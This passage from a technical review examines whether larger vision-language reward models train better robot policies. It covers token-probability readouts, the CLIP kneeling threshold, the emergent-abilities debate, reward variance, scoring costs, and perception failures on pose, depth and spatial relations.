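| 14B | 78.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 65.3 |

Lian and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 8 billion parameters. The gain is smaller there partly because going from 8 to 14 billion is only about 0.8 of a doubling, while going from 1 to 8 billion is three doublings. The gain per doubling still shrinks by more than two-thirds in the first three columns, but in the last column it grows from 1.7 points to 2.3.

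Even that may be noise. The paper's main results appear to include the same 8-billion-parameter model, with identical accuracy on familiar videos, but there its accuracy on new generators is 80.1% and 60.3% instead of 81.4% and 63.5%. If repeated evaluations can differ by 1 to 3 points, the table isn't precise enough to show how accuracy changes between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model may already have all the capacity the task requires, and that the 14-billion model probably needs more data than they had. On videos from new generators, the average gap between the scores of passes and fails narrows at 14 billion, which they cite as a sign of overfitting. This is weak evidence, since a model can use a narrower range of scores without ranking the videos any worse. They didn't test either explanation. Training all three sizes on half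 the data would help test the second, because the largest model should lose the most accuracy if it is short of data.

Errors in the labels may also limit the gains. In a trial with five annotators, two people agreed only 77% of the time on whether a video passed. In a simple model where annotators err independently and half the videos deserve to pass, that agreement implies an error rate of about 13%. Even a perfect judge would then be scored as right on only about 87% of the pairs, so a larger model has less room to improve than the percentages suggest.

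### Written answers and token probabilities

TOPReward changes how the score is read out without changing the model. It scores a video by the probability the model gives to the word "True". Chen and colleagues compared it with Ma and colleagues' shuffled-frame prompt, which asks the model to write percentages. The table gives the VOC on 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets, with 20 successful episodes from each.

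| Model | Written percentages | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL is far behind Gemini with written answers, but with token probabilities it is far ahead of Gemini's better score, and Molmo2, another open model, almost catches up with it. Taken at face value, this removes all of Qwen's apparent weakness at putting frames in order. An 8-billion-parameter model evidently gets much more from the video than its written percentages show.

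But the two methods also present the frames differently. The written method shows the model all the frames at once in shuffled order. TOPReward shows it a series of clips with the frames in their normal order, each clip starting at the beginning and running a little longer than the last. A model that gives longer clips higher scores would get an excellent VOC. A fairer test of the readout would ask the model to write a percentage after each of the same clips.

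In Chen and colleagues' test with wrong instructions, the average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. Clip length therefore can't be the whole explanation, though recognising the wrong task is easier than recognising a failed attempt at the right one.

A separate test of failures used 279 videos and a success score that combines the rise in the "True" probability during the video with a yes-or-no question at the end. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the written method. This gap probably overstates the effect of the readout too, because the written method was scored by the VOC of its percentages and never had to answer whether the robot succeeded.

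Liang and colleagues had much less success with TOPReward. On their six robot set-ups, the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a VOC of 0.40 and a ranking score of 0.13. Different videos can't easily explain this, because both groups used recordings of a Jaco robot arm from Open X-Embodiment, and Chen and colleagues report a VOC of 0.91 there while Liang and colleagues report 0.50. The two groups calculate VOC slightly differently and may have used different episodes, but a gap this wide suggests they also ran the model differently.

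The prompt format may partly explain why the method made Gemini worse. Chat models normally receive their input wrapped in markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and Google's interface always adds such markers. When Chen and colleagues added them for Qwen and Molmo2, average VOC on three robots fell from 0.95 to 0.50 for Qwen and from 0.65 to 0.52 for Molmo2. Because formatting can lower the score this much, the method needs checking on each new model before anyone trains a robot with it.

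Size has no consistent effect when the score comes from token probabilities. Chen and colleagues compared the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models on three tests, in addition to the Open X-Embodiment results described earlier.

| Test | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| VOC on 497 successful episodes | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Matching videos to instructions (chance is 0.05) | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Separating successes from failures (AUROC) | 0.94 | 0.97 |

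The larger model is better at detecting failures, arguably the most important ability for a reward, but worse on the other two tests. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, where the models write their answers, the 32-billion-parameter model estimated progress clearly better than the 8-billion one. Some of that advantage may come from skill at writing a suitable number, which isn't needed when the score is read from a token probability. Testing both model sizes with both readouts on the same videos would show how much.

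Token probabilities aren't always the better choice, however. Lian and colleagues trained video reward models with several readouts, including the probability of "Yes". When the models judged how well videos matched their text, the "Yes" scores took only a few distinct values. So many pairs tied that accuracy on new generators was 31%, compared with 60% for a small added network that combines information from several of the model's layers. Going from 1 to 14 billion parameters gained only 7 points on the same task. But a more ordinary readout, a special token feeding a linear layer, reached 58%, so most of the 29-point gap between readouts comes from the failure of the "Yes" scores.

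Whether reasoning before the answer helps is less clear, since Memmel and colleagues' results for Gemini and GPT-5.5 point in different directions.

### The case for scale

The success of this fine-tuning may depend on large-scale pretraining. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with a 500-million-parameter network of an older design and training both on the same simulated successes and failures. On unseen tasks, the ranking score was 0.92 with Qwen3-VL and −0.14 with the smaller network, which is no better than chance. The smaller network used image and text features from pretrained encoders, but it had to learn how to combine them from a few thousand episodes.

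This is good evidence that a reward model needs broad pretraining on images and text together. It is weaker evidence that parameter count matters, because the two networks differ in design and pretraining as well as size. It also doesn't suggest that 4 billion parameters are too few.

On RoboRewardBench, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter RoboReward also beats the 4-billion-parameter one by 0.180, so size still matters there even with good data. But the lead is small on the episodes that people scored and absent on Liang and colleagues' robots, and Robometer's training method closes more than half of it. Lee and colleagues also used a different learning rate for each size, which may explain a little of the gap.

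The last argument is that a small model may do well only because a stronger one taught it through the labels, as GPT-5 mini did for RoboReward. Lee and colleagues call this labeling process a teacher that is too slow to run while a robot is learning but suitable for producing training data once. But the process didn't use the largest model available. GPT-5 mini is the middle of three sizes, and the Qwen model that wrote the new instructions has only 4 billion parameters.

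The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward also outperformed its teacher, GPT-5 mini, on RoboArena, where people supplied the scores. Its error was 0.768, compared with 0.862 for GPT-5 mini, probably because its training data included about 7,300 RoboArena episodes with human scores. Larger models might still produce better labels, which would let scale improve small reward models indirectly. One test would be to relabel the same videos with teachers of several sizes and fine-tune the same 4-billion-parameter model on each set of labels.

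## When a more accurate reward yields a better policy

More accurate rewards usually produce better policies, but not in proportion. Training favours the behaviour that scores highest, so a gain in accuracy may have no visible effect until the intended behaviour scores higher than any other, when success can rise sharply. This would explain the kneeling experiment, in which reward accuracy improved steadily across four CLIP models but only the largest produced a humanoid that knelt.

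### When kneeling overtakes standing

In an example with invented scores, a humanoid can only stand or kneel, and its reward is the CLIP score for "a humanoid robot kneeling". Standing scores 0.262 under both a smaller and a larger model. Kneeling scores 0.258 under the smaller model and 0.271 under the larger one.

Over an episode of 100 steps, standing earns 26.2 under either model. Kneeling earns 25.8 under the smaller model and 27.1 under the larger, so the best policy kneels only under the larger model. The 5% increase in the score for kneeling raises the success rate from 0% to 100%.

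Measures of reward accuracy don't show this switch because they average over a whole set of images. Suppose half the images in a test set show the humanoid kneeling, a quarter show it standing, and a quarter show it lying on the floor, which scores 0.230. The table shows what happens as the kneeling score rises and the other scores stay the same.

| Kneeling score | Correlation with the labels | EPIC distance | Best policy |
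|---|---|---|---|
| 0.258 | 0.47 | 0.52 | stands |
| 0.261 | 0.55 | 0.47 | stands |
| 0.263 | 0.60 | 0.45 | kneels |
| 0.271 | 0.74 | 0.36 | kneels |

The EPIC distance hardly changes between the second and third rows, where the policy switches, but falls much more between the third and fourth, where the policy stays the same. Even in the first row, the correlation is well above zero because kneeling scores far higher than lying down, but this doesn't help because the humanoid can earn more by standing.

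Kneeling probably has to outscore standing by more than a tiny margin, because the humanoid starts upright and passes through other poses on the way down. Rocamonde and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about 60% of an immediate one. If the descent takes ten steps in poses that score 0.250, kneeling must outscore standing by about 0.008 to earn more total discounted reward (ignoring the end of the episode). The larger model's margin of 0.009 is just enough.

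This explanation fits the kneeling results, but so do others. A simple check would be to score the final poses of the three failed policies, using the model that trained each one. If those poses outscore kneeling, the reward was at fault. If kneeling scores higher, the learning algorithm failed to find the better behaviour, and a longer run or different settings might have worked even with a smaller model.

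Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a formal version of the same idea. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Under the best policy for that objective, the probability of an episode $\tau$ is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its probability under the starting policy, $r(\tau)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If one behaviour earns $\Delta$ more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

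With a penalty of this kind, the trained policy shifts from standing to kneeling gradually, but over a narrow range of scores. Suppose the starting policy kneels in one episode out of a thousand and otherwise stands, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If kneeling scores 0.265 per step, it earns 0.3 more than standing over a 100-step episode, and the trained policy kneels about 2% of the time. At a score of 0.268 it kneels 29% of the time, and at 0.271 it kneels 89% of the time.

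When the penalty is strong, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average for the behaviours it competes with, but when the penalty is weak, only the highest-scoring behaviours survive. Under the smaller model, kneeling could therefore spread at first because it scores higher than lying on the floor, then disappear as standing takes over.

Luo and colleagues tested the rule about average reward on simulated robots that sometimes opened the wrong drawer. They subtracted the average reward for all episodes from the average for wrong-drawer episodes. This difference had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in how often the trained policies opened the wrong drawer. The AUROC for telling successes from wrong-drawer episodes had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

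### The dispute over sudden abilities

Rocamonde and colleagues compare their jump from 0% to 100% to a pattern that *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes in language models. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly with scale, but its ability at a specific task can appear abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

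Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of $L$ digits right with probability

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}.$$

For a four-digit answer, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right, which is a much steadier improvement.

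Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more test problems, they found that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures.

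*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that this explains every case, arguing that some of the smooth measures track the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice test, the measure should reflect whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones. But the Brier score, which measures squared error in a model's probabilities, can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model can halve its score from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly instead of putting it all on one letter.

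*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and within single training runs.

The kneeling result partly fits both positions. The jump remains under a finer measure of success. Rocamonde and colleagues recorded roughly how many of the 100 steps each humanoid spent kneeling, and the agents trained with the two largest models still differed starkly. The threshold arises in training, which turns a small difference between scores into different behaviour.

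A smooth quantity could still lie behind the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, a hidden score that grows with scale $s$ and an ability that appears once the score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$z_s=a\log s+b,\qquad A_s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_s>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the humanoid, $z_s$ would be kneeling's lead over its best rival, and $\tau$ would be zero or slightly more.

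In principle, one could predict the model size at which kneeling starts to work, but it is hard to know the best rival pose in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a similar objection to smooth measures in general, that researchers may recognise the right one only after they have seen the jump. For rewards, a partial solution is to look at the poses that policies settle into under small models, which are good candidates for the rival. Checking whether kneeling's reward gains on theirs as the models grow would take little computation.

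Four models are also too few to show that the change is sudden. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread over a wide range of scales, a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden change. A CLIP model sized between the two largest might have produced a humanoid that knelt some of the time.

### RoboReward's policy experiments

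Baumli and colleagues' Playhouse agents did better with more accurate rewards, but the reward models also differed in size and sometimes in architecture. Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled test on three simulated robot-arm tasks (Lift, Can and Square). They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model to score episodes from 1 to 5 and saved it at several stages of training. For each saved version and the released model, they measured the error on held-out episodes and trained policies on the model's rewards until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

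In this experiment, accuracy depended on the amount of fine-tuning, not model size. Differences in parameter count or architecture therefore can't explain the result, which makes it better evidence for the third premise, that more accurate rewards produce better policies. It is only indirect evidence for scaling. It gives some reason to expect a better policy from a larger model if that model is more accurate and its remaining errors are no more harmful than a smaller model's.

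The correlation may also overstate the benefit of a modest gain in accuracy. The released model had no training on these tasks, so it was probably much less accurate than the other versions. A few extreme points like that can account for much of a correlation, and differences between the three tasks could also contribute. The relationship looks weaker in work on language models, where *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies.

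The kind of score also matters. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give yes-or-no judgements, policies learned from them considerably more slowly than from its progress scores. The progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own yes-or-no reward. Yes-or-no rewards can therefore work well on these tasks, so errors in the model's judgements presumably caused the slower learning.

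Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a real WidowX robot arm for two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and during training the policy received a single reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | RoboRewardBench error | Toy monkey | Drawer |
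|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained for robotics. RoboReward's lead over it, 10 successes to 2 with the monkey and 16 to 9 with the drawer, is probably not due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and the human is less certain, especially on the drawer task, where it is only two trials. Lee and colleagues also seem to have trained just one policy for each reward and task, so the twenty trials of each policy don't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

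These results don't show that larger reward models train better policies. Google's model probably has more than 8 billion parameters, in which case the smaller model trained the better policies. Fine-tuning more plausibly explains the difference. RoboReward's training data included about 3,800 episodes from the same type of robot, but it didn't include either of these two tasks.

On the 100 benchmark episodes from that type of robot, RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.77 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 has an error of 1.00. The error is 0.91 for RoboReward 4B and 0.98 for the released Qwen3-VL 8B. Training policies with rewards from these last two models would have helped separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues tried only RoboReward 8B on the robot.

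Some of Gemini's mistakes can change which behaviour scores highest. It gave a 5 to an episode in which the drawer stayed shut and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. If that scores as well as placing the monkey on the towel, letting go doesn't increase the policy's reward.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The kneeling example assumes that training eventually finds the highest-scoring behaviour. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward can make learning arbitrarily slow. They define accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. But policy-gradient training, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, depends on the size of those gaps. If everything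 the policy is likely to produce scores about the same, each update changes the policy very little.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the current policy's outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3},$$

where Var is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training.

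With only two behaviours, the variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the probability of kneeling and $\Delta$ is how much higher kneeling scores than the other behaviour. If $\Delta$ grows from 0.001 to 0.009, the variance rises 81-fold and the minimum time falls by a factor of about four. A larger model could therefore speed up learning even when a smaller one already ranks the behaviours correctly. Multiplying every score by nine would also raise the variance 81-fold, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

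In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. One reward they tested ranked every pair correctly, but they had deliberately squeezed its scores together, so its variance was only 0.11. Ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's outputs correctly. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the ground-truth reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the less accurate rewards worked better than the ground truth itself.

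After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and a broader accuracy measure had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial reward, and the comparison covered only a handful of reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward and may then fall.

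Which reward works best also depends on the policy being trained. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. A reward can give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A benchmark ranking, whether or not it favours larger models, may therefore not predict which reward will work best for a particular robot.

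The proofs concern language models trained by policy gradient, and some assume a simplified policy in which every possible output has its own adjustable probability. The humanoid and WidowX experiments used a different algorithm, so the proofs don't apply to them directly. But a robot could have a similar problem. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time, like the starting policy on the monkey task, has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A perfect yes-or-no reward would then give all ten episodes the same score, while a progress score might distinguish between them. The human reward on the WidowX was yes-or-no and still gave the best policies, so this isn't always a serious problem.

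Low prediction error on a test set doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The trained policy can still have high regret, which is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best possible policy. Luo and colleagues cite this result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025).

A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce a policy that fails. In an invented example, a reward model scores 99% of test episodes correctly but gives a 5 to the other 1%, which are complete failures. On the scale from 1 to 5, its mean absolute error is only 0.04, far lower than that of any model on RoboRewardBench. If that kind of failure is easier to produce than success, training may well lead to a policy that fails this way in every episode.

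### The cost of a larger reward model

A larger model also takes more computation to run, and how much this matters depends on how often training requires a score. Rocamonde and colleagues scored the humanoid at every step, so each run meant rendering and scoring about 10 million frames, in batches of 3,200 spread over four graphics processors. Lee and colleagues' real robot required only one score per episode. With episodes of at most 70 steps, a run of 6,000 steps requires at least 86 scores, or 106 if the 20 warm-up episodes are extra and also scored. Luo and colleagues' simulated robots fall in between, with 5,040 episodes per training run.

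Memmel and colleagues' cost of about 3.5 cents to score one video with Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a sense of the difference.

| Training run | Scores needed | Cost at 3.5 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm | 86 | $3 |
| Simulated robot arm | 5,040 | $176 |
| Simulated humanoid | 10 million | $350,000 |

Scoring a single frame should cost less than scoring a video, but even at a hundredth of the price, the humanoid run would cost $3,500. Speed is also a problem. At one second per score, 86 scores take about a minute and a half, but 10 million take about 116 days unless many run in parallel.

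On a real robot, compute is hardly a reason to prefer a small reward model if one score per episode is enough. When every simulated step needs a score, a large generative model is practical only if it scores fewer steps or if a smaller model is trained to imitate it. But with less frequent scoring, a single score for 70 steps doesn't show which steps helped.

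## Tasks that larger models still misjudge

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the failures they saw, and so far they have been partly right. The best frontier model of 2026 judges where things are in a two-dimensional image as well as people do, and it is well ahead of its rivals at reading body pose. Adding parameters within one generation has helped less consistently, and it didn't help at all in one direct test of judging the order of events. Some failures happen because the camera misses what matters or the instruction leaves it out, not because of the model.

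### Small differences in pose

With the largest CLIP model as its reward, the humanoid learned five of the eight poses Rocamonde and colleagues tried, each with a success rate of 100%. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Further work on the captions and training settings brought no major improvement.

The failures at crossing arms and standing on one leg may have different causes. A humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is simply standing, so CLIP may score the two poses almost equally. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid has round feet, in which case even a perfect reward would not help.

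Both explanations are guesses, but the reward's role in them would be easy to test. One could set the humanoid's joints by hand in the one-legged pose, render a picture and compare its CLIP score with the score for standing. If the one-legged pose scores clearly higher, the fault probably lies with the physics or the learning algorithm. Scoring the same pictures with smaller CLIP models would show whether model size helps with poses other than kneeling.

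Newer models are much better at this kind of perception. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on 34 visual abilities. On pose estimation, locating a body's joints in an image, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.2, the next-best model 52.5 and a specialist system 83.6. On telling apart images that differ in fine details, Astra scored 86.1 and people 96.5. A model this good at finding elbows and wrists can probably tell crossed arms from hanging ones. But these scores compare models from different developers, so they don't show how much of the progress came from size.

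### CLIP's blind spots

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), an older study, tested directly whether enlarging CLIP fixes its errors. The researchers looked for pairs of images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings (a cosine above 0.95) but clearly different embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained without text (a cosine below 0.6). One question based on these pairs is whether a dog faces left or right. The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and collected 15 pairs of each kind. They then tested whether CLIP-style models with 428 million to 5 billion parameters could match two captions to two images.

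One study concluded that more parameters and training data helped with only two of nine kinds of visual feature: colour and appearance, and state and condition. A 5-billion-parameter model matched 2 of 15 pairs correctly for orientation and 4 of 15 for position, while random matching would get about 4 of 15 right.

The models come from several teams, so most comparisons between them reflect differences in training data as well as size. The exception is MetaCLIP, which appears in two sizes. Going from 428 million to 986 million parameters raised its average from 23.7% to 25.2%, a gain of two pairs out of 135. Another team's model, with the same architecture and size as the larger MetaCLIP but different training, scored 39.3%. With 15 pairs per kind, results for any single kind are very noisy, but the totals suggest that training mattered much more than size.

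Generative models inherited some of these errors because many of them used CLIP to process images. Across question types, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models built on CLIP, had a correlation of more than 0.7 with CLIP's scores. A larger language model attached to the same encoder would still have received images with some details blurred.

### Contact and completion

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the Google model that did poorly at training the WidowX arm, made scoring errors that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to the video in which the drawer stayed shut, 2 out of 5 to the one in which the robot opened the drawer, and 5 out of 5 to the one in which the toy monkey was held above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe these videos, it got the scenery right, down to the "Green Beans" label on a can. But it described the gripper closing around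 the handle in the first video and the toy coming to rest on the towel in the third, neither of which the videos clearly show. Its description of the second video stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, ready to grasp. Lee and colleagues think the model fills in a typical course of events from partial evidence and loses track of what happens late in the video.

That seems right for the first video, but the second error may have a simpler cause. The description ends three seconds in, while the other two run to seven and eight seconds. If the software that picks frames from the video skipped the last moments of a short clip, the model never saw the drawer open. The third case is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues say in one passage that the toy is obviously hovering and in another that the final frame is ambiguous.

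Three hand-picked examples from one model can't show how common such errors are or whether larger models make fewer of them. RoboRewardBench is also a weak test for these errors outside RoboArena, because its made-up failures include hardly any missed grasps or objects left hanging.

Telling a hovering toy from a resting one requires judging depth, so general tests of depth perception give some indication of how well models can do it. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists scores on PerceptionBench, a set of questions about basic visual skills. On depth, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8%, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 55.5% and Claude Fable 5 51.5%. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra estimated depth with the lowest error of the six models they tested, but its error was still about 40% higher than a specialist system's (0.63 against 0.44). Newer models are getting better at judging depth, but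 it is still one of their weaker skills.

### Precise assembly

The hardest tasks in OpenGVL are two that Budzianowski and colleagues keep hidden so that developers can't train on them. Both show the final assembly of electronics, which takes many steps and sub-millimetre precision. A person does the work in one dataset, and two robot arms do it in the other.

Without worked examples, the models put the frames in order no better than chance. Two examples usually raised the value-order correlation, but many scores were still only about 0.1 to 0.3, and very few reached 0.7. Because examples helped, the errors probably came partly from the models not having learned what the steps of this assembly look like. A model that had learned this might need no examples.

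The remaining failures may be due to limited resolution. If the camera's view is 50 cm wide and the image is 1,000 pixels wide, half a millimetre is a single pixel. The benchmark also samples only 15 frames per episode, which may miss whole steps of a long procedure. A larger language model can't recover details missing from its input. Repeating the test with close-up images and more frames would show how much of the failure remains.

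### The same model on different robots

A model's average error can hide large differences between datasets. On RoboRewardBench, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.370 on a set of pick-and-place tasks from San Diego and 1.491 on a Korean set in which the robot pushes and turns objects without gripping them. Its errors across the 23 datasets ranged from 0.283 to 1.789.

The effect of size varies just as much. The table gives the error of four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on five of the datasets.

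| Dataset | What the robot does | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin VIOLA | sets a table, makes coffee | 2.733 | 1.617 | 0.850 | 0.267 |
| Austin Sirius | inserts gears or coffee pods | 1.632 | 1.253 | 0.782 | 0.575 |
| KAIST | pushes and turns objects | 1.566 | 1.453 | 1.151 | 0.887 |
| Berkeley Bridge | various household tasks | 1.430 | 1.120 | 1.150 | 1.180 |
| UTokyo xArm Bimanual | reaches for and unfolds a towel | 1.690 | 1.310 | 1.704 | 2.141 |

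The 72-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the 23 datasets, with a lower error on 17 and a higher error on 6. On the first task, increasing the model's size removes nearly all of the error. On Berkeley Bridge, which uses the same type of robot arm as Lee and colleagues' policy experiments, accuracy does not improve beyond 7 billion parameters.

The strangest results are on the towel dataset, where the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has the lowest error of all 22 models, at 1.000. The 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions do worse, at 1.085 and 1.423. Choosing scores at random would give an expected error of at most 2.0, whatever the mix of true scores. The largest Qwen2.5-VL has an error of 2.141, which suggests that its scores lean the wrong way and not merely that its perception is weak.

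The labels may be partly responsible. It is hard to say when a half-unfolded towel goes from a 3 to a 4, and GPT-5 mini helped create and check the labels. The dataset also has only 71 test episodes. It would be worth having several people score the same videos before concluding that larger models do worse on the towel task.

The Korean dataset is easier to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher error (1.491) than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.113) and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.849). Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 400 examples from the same dataset, reached 0.396. Some of that gain may come from learning how the labels were assigned, but the videos evidently contain enough information to predict the scores well. Fine-tuning on relevant data lowered the error, while moving to a newer and probably larger general model did not.

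### Spatial relations

A reward for "put the cup to the left of the bowl" depends on a spatial relation, and a model that gets the relation wrong may reward moving the wrong object. The most systematic study of how such errors change with size is by Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*. They tested 26 models from the Qwen and InternVL families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images. They varied the image size as well, and fitted the share of wrong answers with

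$$L(N,R)=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{R^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the language model, $R$ is the number of tokens into which the model turns the image, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The constant $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large both became.

If all failures came from insufficient model size or resolution, the error floor $e_\infty$ would be zero. It was practically zero in most fits, but at least 0.20 in 20% of the fits for perception questions and 33% of those for reasoning questions. The skill a question required explained much more of the variation in this floor than the type of scene did. The floor was usually close to zero for reading text, but it was 0.78 for reasoning about aerial and satellite images.

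Zhao and colleagues also followed individual questions and report that about a third stay wrong at every model size and image resolution. Their criterion is actually a little looser, since it includes any question with an average accuracy below 20% within a model series. Each InternVL series has six model sizes, so a question that only the largest model answers correctly, at every resolution, would average 17% and count as never improving. Such questions can't be common, though, because the probability of the correct answer for the whole group rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of configurations with the least compute and the quarter with the most. It rose by 0.239 for moderately difficult questions.

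An incorrect answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of these questions may be faulty. The floors also apply only to these model families, which use training data and image encoders from 2024 and 2025. A different kind of model could have a lower floor on the same questions.

Spatial skill probably depends in part on the size of the image encoder. *MultihopSpatial* (2026), a benchmark of questions that combine several spatial relations, found limited gains from enlarging the language model alone. The big improvement came when the image encoder grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, while models that kept a small encoder, such as Qwen3-VL, levelled off early. Other things may have changed along with the encoder, so this doesn't prove that the larger encoder caused the improvement. But it fits the results from CLIP, and it suggests that total parameter count is a poor guide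 to spatial skill when most of the parameters are in the language model.

Other studies support the scaling premise more strongly. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), models could match a scene by the objects in it or by the relation between them. The share of relational choices rose from 26% to 100% across the sizes of Gemma-4, and from 50% to 89% between the 0.8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. This shows that larger models rely more on relations, but not that they can judge a gap of a few millimetres.

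*More Than Seeing* (2026) has the better-controlled design, with models of several sizes trained on the same data. Accuracy on spatial reasoning rose with each increase in size, from 15% for the smallest model to 44% for the largest. But all the test questions were in text, and accuracy rose almost as much, from 15% to 40%, for models trained in the same way without the content of the images. Most of the gain therefore comes from better reasoning about a described scene, while a reward model also has to identify what is in the scene correctly.

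Rasheed and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra did about as well as people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning (96.0 versus 95.8), while the other five models scored between 79 and 89. Astra still trailed people on questions about three dimensions or several views (89.6 versus 94.1). Zhao and colleagues used different questions, so these results don't show that newer models have overcome the limits they found, but they are a good reason not to treat a limit measured on 2025 models as permanent.

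*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, solving 65.6% within three attempts, but it solved only 27.5% of the counting questions. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so its results are a poor guide to how often Astra miscounts in ordinary use. In Rasheed and colleagues' tests, Astra scored 82.7 on counting, against 94.0 for people. Still, the модels failed on questions that people find easy, and a reward model usually gets one attempt per episode rather than three.

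### Negation and the order of events

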